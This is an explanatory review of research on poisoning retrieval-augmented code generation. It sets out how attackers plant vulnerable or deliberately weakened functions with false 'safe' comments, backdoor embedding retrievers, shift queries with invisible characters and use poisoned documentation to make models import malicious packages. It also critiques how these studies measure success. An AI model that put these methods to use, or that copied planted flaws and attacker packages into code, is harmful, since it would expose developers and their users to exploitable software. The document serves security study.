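# Poisoning attacks that corrupt the output of retrieval-augmented code generation

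## How does retrieval-augmented code generation work, and what does it mean to poison it?

In retrieval-augmented code generation (RACG), a system fetches code or documentation from an external collection and gives it to a language model together with the user's request. The collection is the knowledge base, the component that searches it is the retriever, and the language model that writes the code is the generator. RACG is used because a model has not been trained on a company's private code, may reproduce an outdated version of a library, and sometimes invents functions that no library contains.

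The contents of the knowledge base vary. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers, found that systems typically search the repository the programmer is working in, and sometimes documentation for outside libraries as well. Some newer systems also use question-and-answer sites, tutorials, blogs and records of past repairs.

Much of that material comes from strangers. An attacker poisons an RACG system by planting an item in it, called a poisoned entry, so that the generator writes code the attacker wants and the user did not ask for. The attacker needs no access to the generator.

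### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a programmer asks for a Java function that lets a user download a log file by name. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) uses such a function to illustrate its attack, and its test system has all the usual stages of retrieval-augmented code generation.

The system indexes its knowledge base before any request arrives. Gadey and colleagues filled theirs with 12,053 functions from ReposVul, a dataset that pairs real vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, and kept only the repaired ones. An embedding model turned each function into a list of 1,024 numbers, which the system stored for searching. If the source material is whole files, the system cuts them into chunks before embedding them. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this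 and found that cutting at function boundaries scored 3.57 to 5.64 percentage points below the others on its main benchmark. Chunking also matters to an attacker because the retriever returns chunks rather than files, so a malicious passage that straddles a cut may reach the generator in pieces.

When the request comes in, the retriever gives every entry a relevance score and returns the best few. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, with *q* for the query, *C* for the knowledge base and *s* for the scoring function:

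$$R(q, C, k) = \operatorname{top\text{-}k}_{c \in C}\; s(q, c)$$

For the log-file request, functions that read files, serve downloads or handle logs would be at the top of the list. The number *k* is small because the prompt has limited space.

Some systems then re-rank the retrieved entries. The retriever compares separate summaries of the query and each entry, while a re-ranker processes the query and one candidate together, which is slower but usually more accurate. The re-ranker keeps a shorter list, *E*<sub>q</sub>; Gadey and colleagues kept three entries. In these systems, a poisoned entry must be selected by both the retriever and the re-ranker.

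Finally the system pastes the surviving entries and the request into a template, and the generator writes its answer *y*:

$$y = \mathrm{LLM}(q, E_q)$$

The generator produces the answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. *When More Retrieval Hurts* (2025), which concerns automated code review, writes this out for a prompt *s* that contains the instruction, the retrieved examples and the user's code:

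$$p(y \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid s, y_{1:i-1})$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's fixed parameters. Each token depends on the whole of *s*, but the formula has no term for where each part of *s* came from, so a function copied from a stranger's repository enters it in the same way as one from the company's own.

This influence also makes retrieval useful. A generator that ignored its context would be immune to poisoning but would gain nothing from the knowledge base. In tests by Wu and colleagues, generators without retrieval exactly reproduced the reference completion in 34.13% of tasks that called code from other files. With retrieval and the best chunking method, they did so in 46.23%. On a second benchmark, the rate rose from 9.14% to 28.40%.

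In the log-file example, the clean entry takes the file name the user supplied, checks that it stays within the log folder, and opens the file. The poisoned entry of Gadey and colleagues has the same signature and does the same job, but it replaces the check with a call that only strips surrounding spaces. A generator that follows this entry gives the programmer a function that downloads logs but also lets an outsider request files elsewhere on the server. This flaw is called path traversal. It is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness, in which SQL injection (slipping database commands into user input) is number 89. A CVE number, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, instead identifies one disclosed instance of a weakness in a particular product.

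Real tools increasingly depart from this fixed sequence. Tao and colleagues describe a move towards agents, in which the model issues search commands, opens files and determines when to stop. The pipeline then runs several times with queries the model wrote. Gadey and colleagues tested the fixed sequence.

### Matching on words and matching on meaning

The scoring function *s* comes in two main kinds, and the same poisoned entry can do well under one and badly under the other.

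Keyword retrieval, for which BM25 is the standard formula, scores an entry by the tokens it shares with the query. A shared token adds more to the score if it is rare in the collection and if it occurs often in the entry, and the formula corrects for the entry's length. Keyword retrieval needs no training and is good at exact identifiers, but it doesn't match different words with similar meanings. If the query contains "download" and "log", those words add nothing to the score of a function whose comments mention exporting audit records, even though that function might be just what the programmer needs.

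Embedding retrieval, also called dense retrieval, uses a neural network to turn the query and each entry into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(q, c) = \frac{f(q) \cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(q) \rVert \, \lVert g(c) \rVert}$$

where *f* encodes queries and *g* encodes entries; often they are the same network. Audit records and logs can now match without a word in common.

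*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the file behind one code change in pandas, a Python library for data tables, using two descriptions of the change. When the description stated the faulty behaviour in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh. When the description was the programmer's original title, which contained the words "DOC" and "docs", BM25 favoured documentation files and ranked the right one eighth, while the embedding model ranked it first. Across the paper's benchmark, a fixed combination of the two rankings beat either alone, and none of the methods tried could predict which retriever would do better on a given query. An attacker who does not know which retriever the victim uses faces the same uncertainty.

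Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, tested how the choice of retriever affects poisoning. They used one embedding model to select vulnerable functions that resembled each query, then planted them in systems that searched with either a different embedding model or BM25. With one planted function per query, 38% of the examples that the embedding retriever returned were vulnerable, compared with 5% for BM25. Lin and colleagues attributed the gap to BM25 ranking functions differently from the model used to select the poison. That explanation seems right, but it means the result is weak evidence that keyword search would withstand an attacker who wrote entries to share words with the query, since this attacker selected functions for similar meaning.

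### Where an attacker can get in

The knowledge base is the most exposed part of the system. Operators often build it by scraping GitHub, Stack Overflow and public issue trackers, so an attacker can publish poisoned material there and wait for it to be collected (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*). Gadey and colleagues instead assume an attacker who contributes to a public code dataset that somebody later loads into an RACG system. Attackers can also plant altered documentation instead of example functions, as in *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025). The attacker in that paper can add documents but cannot edit or delete existing ones, so the poisoned documents have to compete for retrieval with the clean ones they imitate.

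Less is known about how easily such material gets into a working knowledge base. Lin and colleagues and Gadey and colleagues both added the poisoned entries to test collections themselves, so their experiments did not test the step that depends on a victim's carelessness. Support for that step comes from earlier work on malicious contributions to public platforms, some of which concerned Wikipedia rather than code.

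An attacker can also tamper with the retriever. Developers commonly download embedding models from hubs such as Hugging Face, and Li and colleagues consider an attacker who uploads a doctored one. The model behaves normally unless a query contains a chosen common word, such as "file", in which case it inflates the score of any code that carries a particular hidden marker. The attacker still has to get a few marked entries into the knowledge base, but the retriever then ranks them at the top for those queries.

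The attacker's remaining option is to alter the query. Some websites offer to rewrite a user's prompt so that it works better. *RAG-Pull* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025) shows that a malicious site of this kind could add invisible characters that shift the query's vector towards an entry the attacker has chosen. The attack works only if the embedding model does not discard these characters.

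Poisoning a knowledge base is easy to confuse with poisoning training data. An attacker who poisons training data adds malicious examples to what a model learns from, and the bad behaviour ends up in the model's parameters. Poisoning a knowledge base leaves the generator's parameters unchanged. The damage happens while the system is answering, and deleting the poisoned entry stops it. People who could never tamper with the training of a large company's model can still poison a knowledge base. The doctored retriever has features of both, since its maker corrupts the retriever's training in order to exploit the contents of the knowledge base.

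Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that it will follow them. RACG systems are also vulnerable to this because they paste retrieved text straight into the prompt. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats such prompt-based attacks as a separate class, and *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for instructions hidden in web pages, also discusses them separately from poisoned retrieval. The poisoned log-file function contains no instruction. The generator goes wrong by imitating it as an example, so a filter that looks for commands addressed to the model would not catch it. In practice attackers mix the two methods. Two sets of poisoned documents contain comments that are meant to persuade but are not quite orders: those of Ye and colleagues recommend a package, and those of Gadey and colleagues falsely assure the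 reader that the code is safe.

### Why being retrieved is not enough

Every attack on the knowledge base must meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) first set out for systems that answer factual questions. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the poisoned entry for the victim's query. The generation condition is that the poisoned entry, once in the prompt, leads the generator to produce the output the attacker wants.

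Gadey and colleagues combine them in one expression. For query *q*<sub>i</sub>, let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the poisoned entry, *E′*<sub>i</sub> the entries that reach the prompt, *y′*<sub>i</sub> the generated code and *w*<sub>i</sub> the weakness the attacker chose:

$$\mathrm{Succ}_i = \mathbb{1}\left[\, p_i \in E'_i \;\wedge\; \mathrm{CWE}(y'_i, w_i) = 1 \,\right]$$

The value is 1 if the entry was in the prompt and the code has the weakness, and 0 otherwise. The average over all queries is the share of queries for which the entry reached the prompt, multiplied by the share of those for which the code has the weakness, so it is near zero if either share is.

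In their tests, the attack sometimes failed at generation and sometimes at retrieval. For unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502, rebuilding program objects from data an outsider controls), all ten poisoned entries reached the prompt, but only five of the ten answers had the flaw. Gadey and colleagues suggest that the models often substituted a safer method they had learned in training. In a separate test of 50 programming tasks for which the team had prepared no poison, retrieval returned a poisoned entry for only eight. Six of those eight answers were vulnerable, or 12% of all 50.

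The two conditions are also in tension, because an entry must resemble ordinary code for the task in order to be retrieved, but must differ from that code to do harm. Changing a single call in the log-file function is a good compromise because the name, the signature and the rest of the body still match the request.

### What counts as corrupted output

Functional corruption is poisoning meant to change what the generated code does. It has three outcomes. The code may fail, as when the log function crashes or returns the wrong file. It may work but be open to exploitation, as with the missing path check. Or it may import a malicious package that the attacker has uploaded to a public registry, perhaps under a name close to that of a popular library, so that a programmer who installs the package and runs the program runs the attacker's code. Ye and colleagues tested attacks of this last kind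 in Python, Rust and JavaScript.

A resource abuse attack makes the generator write far more than it needs to, which takes more time and energy, while the code still passes its tests. *DRAINCODE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier poisoning as functional corruption to distinguish it from the paper's own attack.

"Functional corruption" is a loose term. To a software engineer, a functional test checks that a program does what its specification asks. A reasonable test of the log function would request an existing log, compare the contents, and perhaps request a missing log to check that the error is sensible. Both the safe and the poisoned versions would pass. Only a test that deliberately tries to reach outside the log folder can tell them apart, and anyone who thought to write that test would probably have noticed the missing check. Much functional corruption therefore leaves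 the code working normally in ordinary use, so the label fits only if "what the code does" includes how it handles input that no ordinary user would send.

Lin and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the damage is hard to see. With DeepSeek-Coder as the generator, raising the number of poisoned entries per query from zero to nine increased the share of vulnerable programs from 25% to 50%, while the output's textual similarity to the correct reference code went from 0.76 to 0.78. Similarity is a poor substitute for running the code, and a one-line flaw would barely affect it. Still, a developer who judged the system by how closely its output resembled good code would have had no warning.

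### What the usual measures miss

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested queries for which the attacker's goal is met, and each team defines that goal for itself. Gadey and colleagues require that the attacker's entry reach the prompt and that the chosen weakness appear in the generated code. Li and colleagues' main ASR, 51.29%, covers only retrieval. It counts cases in which vulnerable code ranked among the top five results, regardless of what the generator then produced, so the two teams' rates are not directly comparable.

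Even a strict ASR does not show that the poison caused a mistake, because the generator might have made it unaided. When Gadey and colleagues replaced every poisoned entry with its clean counterpart, 25 of 85 answers from Code Llama still contained the weakness in question, compared with 79 of 85 under the full attack. The poison clearly had a large effect, but it does not account for all 79. ASR also depends on the judge. For another generator, one language model judged 80% of the answers vulnerable, while a second judged all of the same answers vulnerable.

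The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs that a judge considers to have a security flaw, whether or not the attacker planted it. With no poison at all, Lin and colleagues recorded rates of 18% to 29% across four generators and two retrievers, so only the rise above that baseline is evidence of an attack's effect. Their judge was also a language model, and manual checks found it 77% to 81% accurate, depending on the programming language. An error of that size matters much more when the rate moves by three or four points, as it did in several of their BM25 runs, than when it doubles.

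Pass@1 is the share of tasks for which the model's first answer passes the tests. It is the only one of the three measures that runs the code, so it detects poison that makes programs fail. It does not detect the path traversal. Whether it detects a hostile import depends on whether the attacker's package happens to be installed on the test machine. Without the package, the program stops with an import error and the score falls, but if the package is installed and imitates the real library well enough, the tests pass. Pass@1 can therefore hold steady after poisoning whether the poison had no effect, introduced a serious vulnerability, or made the code take three times as long to generate.

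## How does vulnerable example code spread into generated code?

A generator that receives a function close to what the user asked for tends to follow its structure and can reproduce any flaw in it. An attacker may therefore not need to write new code, because public repositories already contain thousands of functions with known vulnerabilities. In February 2025, Lin and colleagues tested an attacker who picks suitable existing vulnerable functions and adds them to the knowledge base. In September 2026, Gadey and colleagues tested an attacker who custom-builds each poisoned entry from sound code. In both teams' main experiments, the attacker knows in advance which task the victim will request.

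### Planting functions that are already vulnerable

Lin and colleagues also used 12,053 functions from ReposVul, more than half of them in C and the rest in Java, Python and C++. Each function came with a query describing what it does. The query was the function's descriptive comment or, if it had none, a description that a language model wrote after reading the repaired version of the function. In a manual review of a sample, 86% of the queries described the code accurately.

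The repaired versions made up the clean knowledge base, and the attacker drew on the vulnerable versions. For each target query, the attacker used an OpenAI embedding model to find the closest vulnerable examples and planted between one and nine of them in the knowledge base. The victim's system searched with BM25 or a Jina embedding model and put the best match in the prompt. The attacker could not inspect the victim's retriever or send it test queries. Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn the target query from public project requirements, code-review discussions or intercepted team messages.

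The table gives the vulnerability rate for each generator with no poisoned entries, one and nine.

| Generator | Embedding, 0 | Embedding, 1 | Embedding, 9 | BM25, 0 | BM25, 1 | BM25, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

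With embedding retrieval, the first poisoned entry caused most of the increase in vulnerable generated code, although it was 0.008% of the knowledge base. Eight more entries added three to six percentage points. The prompt had room for one example, and the first planted function was already the attacker's best match, so the extra entries raised the share of queries that received a vulnerable example from 38% to only 42%.

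The 38% figure also gives a rough idea of how often a generator reproduces a flaw once it has seen one. Let *h* be the share of queries whose retrieved example was vulnerable. Let *v*<sub>1</sub> be the vulnerability rate of the answers to those queries, and *v*<sub>0</sub> the rate the same queries would have had with clean examples. If the poison changed no other answers, the rise in the overall rate is

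$$\Delta V = h\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

For Code Llama, the rise was 0.19 and *h* was 0.38, so a vulnerable example made a flaw about 50 percentage points more likely (0.19/0.38). The same calculation gives about 42 points for GPT-4o. Vulnerable examples had a considerably larger effect than the overall rates suggest, because most queries did not retrieve one.

### Why keyword search blunted the attack

With BM25, one poisoned entry raised Code Llama's vulnerability rate by only six points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between BM25, which rewards shared words, and the embedding model that the attacker used to select the poison. But BM25's poor retrieval on this dataset also seems to have contributed. In their own check of the two retrievers, BM25 ranked the right function first for 14% of queries, against 79% for the Jina model, probably because the English descriptions used as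 queries shared few words with the code entries.

With a clean knowledge base, the output of the four generators had a textual similarity to the reference code of 0.60 to 0.77 using embedding retrieval, but only 0.16 to 0.24 using BM25. BM25 mostly retrieved unrelated examples, so the generators rarely received either poisoned or helpful code. An operator who chose BM25 for safety because of these results would lose most of the benefit of retrieval.

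The small BM25 rises also need caution. With nine poisoned entries, Code Llama's rate rose by ten points and Llama 3's by eleven, yet only 7% of queries had retrieved a vulnerable example. Even if all of those answers had changed from safe to vulnerable, the rate could have risen by only about seven points, so something other than the poisoned example must explain the remaining three or four. Lin and colleagues set the generators' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but that reduces variation between runs without removing it, and the judge may also have varied. The unexplained part is small next to the 19-point rise under embedding retrieval, but it is a large part of the BM25 rises.

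### More examples, other languages, other weaknesses

Many systems give the generator several examples instead of one. With five poisoned entries planted per query, moving from one retrieved example to three raised the average vulnerability rate from 0.46 to 0.49 under embedding retrieval and from 0.33 to 0.34 under BM25. Lin and colleagues report the embedding retrieval result as a 6.5% increase, which is a relative figure; the absolute increase is three percentage points. Llama 3's rate rose the most, from 0.37 to 0.42. The vulnerable share of retrieved code rose from 41% to 44%, but the generator also received more clean code. The results don't show whether a clean example next to a vulnerable one makes the generator less likely to produce vulnerable code.

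Lin and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that generators write more vulnerable code in C++ and resist poisoning better in Java. When the attacker knew the query, the average rates of vulnerable code in the four languages were between 0.45 and 0.47 with embedding retrieval, and Java's was 0.46. The rates differed more with BM25, with C++ at 0.42 and C at 0.30. When the attacker did not know the query, C++ had the highest average with both retrievers, but Java had the lowest only with embedding retrieval. The effect of language also varied by generator, since Code Llama had a higher rate in C than in Python (0.54 against 0.39), while Llama 3 had a higher rate in Python than in C (0.48 against 0.30). The results by language also have no baseline without poisoning, so a high rate in C++ could mean that poisoning works well there or that these models often write vulnerable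 C++ anyway.

The rate varied much more between weakness types. Among queries that had retrieved vulnerable code, it averaged 0.79 for cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. It was 0.71 for missing authorisation checks and 0.69 for path traversal. At the low end, it was 0.36 for both unrestricted file upload and missing authentication. Copying an example that lacks a check is enough to leave the check out, but this does not by itself explain the differences, because missing authorisation and missing authentication are both absent checks and their rates were far apart. Without a baseline for each weakness, the high rate for request forgery could also reflect functions that would have lacked the protection whatever the example contained.

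The vulnerability rate was also higher when the retrieved example closely resembled the query. It was 0.53 where the similarity was 80% or more and 0.28 where it was below 20%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a generator copies a close match more faithfully. That may well be true, but the attacker had chosen the poison for its similarity to the queries, so close matches were much more likely to be poisoned. In the highest similarity band, 42% of the retrieved examples were vulnerable, compared with 8% in the lowest. The poison alone could explain much of the difference in vulnerability rate.

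### How far the test resembles a real attack

All these numbers are affected by an unusual setup in which the clean knowledge base contained the repaired version of the function that each query described, so a clean system often had the correct answer in its prompt. The attacker's stock contained the vulnerable version of the same function. In many cases, the attacker presumably found this version, and the victim's retriever then had to rank two functions that differed only by a security patch. The vulnerable function's 38% share might be expected if the retriever barely distinguished between the two.

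The test may overstate the attack's success because a real attacker would seldom have a vulnerable copy of the exact function that a victim is about to request. But it may also understate it, because a real knowledge base would seldom contain a perfect secure answer, and a poisoned entry would be retrieved more often if the other entries matched the request less closely. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The setting is most realistic for code that already circulates in both vulnerable and secure forms, such as an old release of a library and its patched successor.

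The other concern is the judge, the language model DeepSeek-V2.5, which Lin and colleagues gave descriptions of specific flaws to check for in each answer. One set of descriptions came from the vulnerable version of the function in the query. If the retriever had returned a vulnerable example, the judge also received a description of that example's flaw. An answer written from a poisoned prompt could therefore be checked for more flaws than the same answer written from a clean one, which gave the judge more chances to call it vulnerable. This may have inflated the effect of poisoning, except when the poisoned example was the vulnerable version of the query's own function, because the two flaws were then the same.

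The judge's ordinary mistakes probably had the opposite effect and hid part of the attack's impact, assuming it made them at the same rates on clean and poisoned runs. In manual checks, its accuracy ranged from 72% for C++ to 84% for Python, a wider range than the 77% to 81% in the paper's summary. Lin and colleagues also tested the judge automatically on every vulnerable function and its repaired version. For C, it caught 72% of the vulnerable functions, and its reported precision of 86% implies that it also flagged about 12% of the repaired ones. At those rates, a true rise of 10 points in flawed code would appear as a rise of only about six, because the measured rise is the true rise multiplied by 0.60 (0.72 minus 0.12). That factor is nearly the same for the other languages.

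It is not known whether the judge was equally accurate across the conditions being compared. Two people checked 360 answers by hand, but all of them came from GPT-4o with embedding retrieval and five poisoned entries per query. Nobody measured the judge's accuracy on answers from a clean knowledge base, although every comparison uses them.

None of this eliminates the 19-point rise. But the paper's abstract overstates the effect of the poisoning, because it reports only the 48% and omits the 29% baseline, the rate at which Code Llama produced vulnerable code without poisoning.

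### Building a flaw into sound code

An attacker who relies on existing vulnerable functions is limited to the ones available. Gadey and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a path traversal flaw in a log-download function but has only an archive-unpacking function with that flaw. The retriever may not return this function for a query about logs, and even if it did, the generator might copy little from it. In their attack, the attacker instead starts with a secure function that already does the expected job and makes it vulnerable.

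The attacker needs to know roughly what task a user will request, but not the exact wording, and plants one entry for each task. The victim's whole system, including the retriever, re-ranker and generator, is a black box to the attacker. To build an entry, the attacker first picks a weakness that suits the function. For example, a database lookup can contain an SQL injection flaw but has no natural place for a buffer overflow.

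The attacker then traces how an outsider's data moves through the function. The data enters at a point called the source and can do harm at an operation called the sink. Safe code has a check between the two. In the log-file function, the source is the file name in the user's request, and the sink is the call that opens the file. The attacker replaces the path check between them with the space-stripping call, so a name that leads to another folder reaches the sink unchanged. A hurried reader could mistake the new call for a cleaning step.

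The same approach works in C. In another of the paper's examples, a function writes a user's message into a fixed-size block of memory. The clean version uses a call that stops when the block is full, while the poisoned version uses a closely related call that keeps writing, so a long message overwrites the memory after the block.

Finally, the attacker adds a comment claiming that the function guards against the vulnerability it contains. For example, the comment on a path traversal entry states that the code validates all file paths. Gadey and colleagues intended the security vocabulary to help the entry match queries that ask for safe code, and the assurance to make the generator less likely to repair the flaw.

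The attack used 85 entries covering ten weaknesses, which made up 0.7% of the knowledge base. Of these, 65 were written by hand in Java and 20 were written in C with a language model's help. For each of the 85 target queries, the matching entry was among the three added to the prompt. The attack succeeded on 68 queries with Qwen 3.5 9B as the generator, 79 with Code Llama 13B and 68 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B.

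Code injection (CWE-94) and server-side request forgery (CWE-918, in which an outsider chooses an address for the server to contact) succeeded on every query with all three generators. Unsafe deserialisation succeeded on half the queries with each. The generators differed on the other weaknesses. All ten input validation entries worked on Qwen and Code Llama, but only four worked on DeepSeek-Coder. Cross-site scripting, which lets an outsider's script run in another user's browser, worked all ten times on Code Llama and six times on Qwen. Each weakness had only five or ten queries, so differences of two or three answers mean little.

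### How much of this did the poison cause?

When clean entries replaced the poisoned ones, Code Llama still produced the relevant weakness in 25 of 85 answers. In another test of Code Llama, Gadey and colleagues kept the flaw but removed the false comment, and the attack succeeded on 77.

| Weakness | Queries | Clean entry | Flaw without comment | Flaw with false comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
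| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Memory bounds errors (CWE-119) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Buffer overflow (CWE-120) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

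A perfect score therefore doesn't always mean that the poison caused every flaw. For input validation, the poison raised the count from zero to ten. The count for cross-site scripting also reached ten, but Code Llama had already produced that flaw six times from clean examples, so the poison accounts for at most four. Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder have no such baseline, and their 68 successes presumably include some flaws that would have appeared anyway.

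Adding the false comment led to two more vulnerable answers, both for SQL injection, and a difference that small could be chance. For eight of the other nine weaknesses, the flaw alone had already succeeded on every query, so the comment could not increase the number of vulnerable answers. It could have done so for deserialisation, but the number stayed the same.

Comments can also instruct the model to write insecure code. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested this on ten open-weight code models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, with the instructions placed in the surrounding code. On average, 86.5% of answers from base models and 84.5% from instruction-tuned models were vulnerable. Such an instruction can create a flaw that the surrounding code lacks, whereas a false assurance accompanies an example that is already flawed. A false assurance might still help get an entry past a human reviewer,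 but Gadey and colleagues did not test that.

Another of their measurements raises a question about the clean baseline. They used CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two pieces of code, to compare Qwen's answers with the poisoned entries and with the sound functions those entries were made from. The average score was 0.594 for the poisoned entries and 0.169 for the originals. They reasonably read the gap as evidence that the answers followed the poisoned entries, but it also suggests that many of those entries were substantial rewrites. If each had differed from its original by a single call, as in the log-file example, an answer similar to the poisoned entry would have been almost as similar to the original.

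If so, the clean and poisoned entries differed in more than the safety check. A rewritten entry might have matched the target query better than the original function did, so Code Llama would have relied less on the clean entry and more on its training. The 25 flawed answers would then partly reflect how Code Llama writes without a good example, and the difference between 25 and 79 would combine the effect of the flaw with the effect of a closer match. The best test would have restored the missing check to each poisoned entry and changed nothing else.

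The results also depend on which model judges them. The main judge was the language model GLM-5.1, which received the name of the target weakness and a description of the code pattern to look for, with instructions to answer "vulnerable" only if it could trace the data from source to sink. When Gadey and colleagues gave the same Qwen answers to DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the success rate rose from 0.80 to 1.00. They preferred GLM-5.1 as the stronger and more conservative model, and took the DeepSeek-Coder-V2 result as confirmation that the attack works regardless of the judge.

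The second judge called all 85 answers vulnerable. It might be right, or it might call nearly any answer vulnerable, and only its verdicts on clean answers could show which. Gadey and colleagues report no such verdicts and no human check of either judge. The two judges disagreed on 17 answers, a fifth of the total, so the success rate for Qwen is uncertain by about that much. The contrast between 25 and 79 for Code Llama is more reliable because the same judge produced both numbers with the same rules.

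### Do made-to-order entries work better?

Gadey and colleagues compare their attack with that of Lin and colleagues, using Code Llama as the generator for both. Across the four weaknesses they selected (path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection), they report an average success rate of 0.97 for their own attack and 0.67 for the earlier one.

The two numbers measure different things. The 0.67 comes from the earlier paper's breakdown by weakness, where the attacker planted five entries per query and the results of the two retrievers were pooled. It covers only queries that retrieved vulnerable code, and an answer counts as vulnerable if the judge found any of the flaws it was checking for. The 0.97 comes from tests with one planted entry per query and embedding retrieval, and an answer counts only if it contains the weakness the attacker chose. The judges and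 tasks also differed. The tasks behind the 0.67 were real functions with published vulnerabilities, while those behind the 0.97 were 35 queries written to go with the poisoned entries.

Some of these differences favour the older attack. Its figure leaves out queries where retrieval failed, which hides its main shortcoming, and counts any listed flaw rather than requiring a particular one. A bigger problem is that neither number subtracts a baseline. In the newer study, Code Llama's average rate for the same four weaknesses was already 0.48 with clean entries, so the poison added about 50 percentage points. The earlier calculation for Code Llama under embedding retrieval also gave about 50 points per vulnerable example. The agreement is partly coincidence, because that calculation covered all weaknesses and used a different judge. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that a flaw made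 for the attack is much more likely than a real one to spread into generated code once the generator has seen it.

Building entries to order seems to help by getting them retrieved more often. All 85 of the built entries reached the prompt, whereas a single planted function reached it for 38% of queries in the earlier study. The comparison is uneven, because the newer system passed three entries to the generator instead of one, and the older attack usually had to outrank a near-identical clean function.

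With one poisoned entry, the earlier attack produced a vulnerability rate of 0.48 for Code Llama over all queries and all weaknesses. Gadey and colleagues misreport this figure as the attack's average success rate on the targeted weaknesses. They also say the attack often needs several poisoned entries per query.

### Evidence that models resist bad examples

Both attacks depend on generators imitating the flaws they are shown, but one experiment found little imitation. In *SoK*, a review of security problems in AI coding tools, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 200 functions from BigVul, another collection of real vulnerabilities. Each model saw the vulnerable version of a function in one condition and the patched version in the other, with the same instructions. Flaws were only 1.0% to 5.5% more common after the vulnerable version, and the difference was not statistically significant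 for any model. Patched examples did not make the answers safer either. One of the six models was GPT-4o, yet the figures of Lin and colleagues imply a rise of about 42 points for that model when the example was vulnerable.

There are reasons to doubt this result. Across the six models, 287 flaws appeared only after the vulnerable version and about 187 only after the patched one. The difference is clearly in the direction we would expect if models imitate the examples, though Wu and colleagues call the result symmetrical. They also got similar results with several sets of instructions, including one to mimic the pattern shown. A model that followed that instruction should produce more flaws from vulnerable code than from patched code, so either the models did not follow it or the method of detecting flaws could not distinguish the two kinds of answer.

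*A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of how code from the surrounding repository affects the security of what a model writes, found an effect between these extremes. Adding one insecure example raised the share of working but exploitable answers by 6.3 percentage points, even though the context also contained a suitable safeguard. Adding the same length of irrelevant code raised it by 0.6 points, so distraction from extra text explains little of the larger increase.

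A vulnerable example may have a larger effect when it closely matches the requested code. In the poisoning experiments, the query asked for roughly the function that the poisoned entry implemented, so the easiest way to answer was to reproduce the entry. When an insecure example is only in the same repository, the model still has to write its own function and has less to copy. If the closeness of the match matters, vulnerable code in a knowledge base does the most harm when the retriever works well, because a good retriever finds entries that the generator can use almost unchanged.

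## How can poisoned documentation make a model import an attacker's package?

Generated code can be sound and still do harm if it imports a package that an attacker controls. Ye and colleagues call this dependency hijacking (a dependency is an outside package that a program needs to run). In September 2025 they published ImportSnare, an attack that uses poisoned documentation to cause it.

Suppose a programmer asks for Python code to draw a chart. Most models would use matplotlib, a popular plotting library. The attacker copies pages of matplotlib example code, adds comments recommending a package with a similar name, and publishes the altered pages where an RACG operator is likely to collect them. The attacker also uploads a malicious package under that name to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. When the request arrives, the retriever returns the altered pages and the generator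 writes code that imports the attacker's package. The programmer runs the code, gets an error because the package is missing, and installs it.

The attacker can leave the upload until last, after seeing which invented names the models adopt. Until then, the registry has nothing to find.

Ye and colleagues write that the attack exploits the generator's trust in retrieved text and the developer's trust in the model's advice. Public registries have contained malicious packages for years, but few programmers came across them. A model's recommendation puts such a package in front of a developer who is about to install it.

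Every line of the generated program may be correct, and if the attacker's package passes each call on to the real matplotlib, the chart appears as expected. Someone who reviewed only the program could object only to an unfamiliar package name. The damage has usually happened before the chart appears. *CHASE* (2026), which describes a detector for malicious Python packages, cites an earlier finding that 87.6% of such packages run their payload when installed or imported.

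Ye and colleagues ran three standard code checkers on DeepSeek-V3's answers for three libraries to see whether poisoning made the code worse in other ways. They found no statistically significant difference between poisoned and clean knowledge bases. This is weak evidence about hijacked code, because DeepSeek-V3 imported the attacker's package for only 27% of the matplotlib queries, 16% of the pandas queries and 1.5% of the numpy queries, so most of the answers were presumably ordinary code. The checkers also don't run the code, so they can't show that a hijacked program still works.

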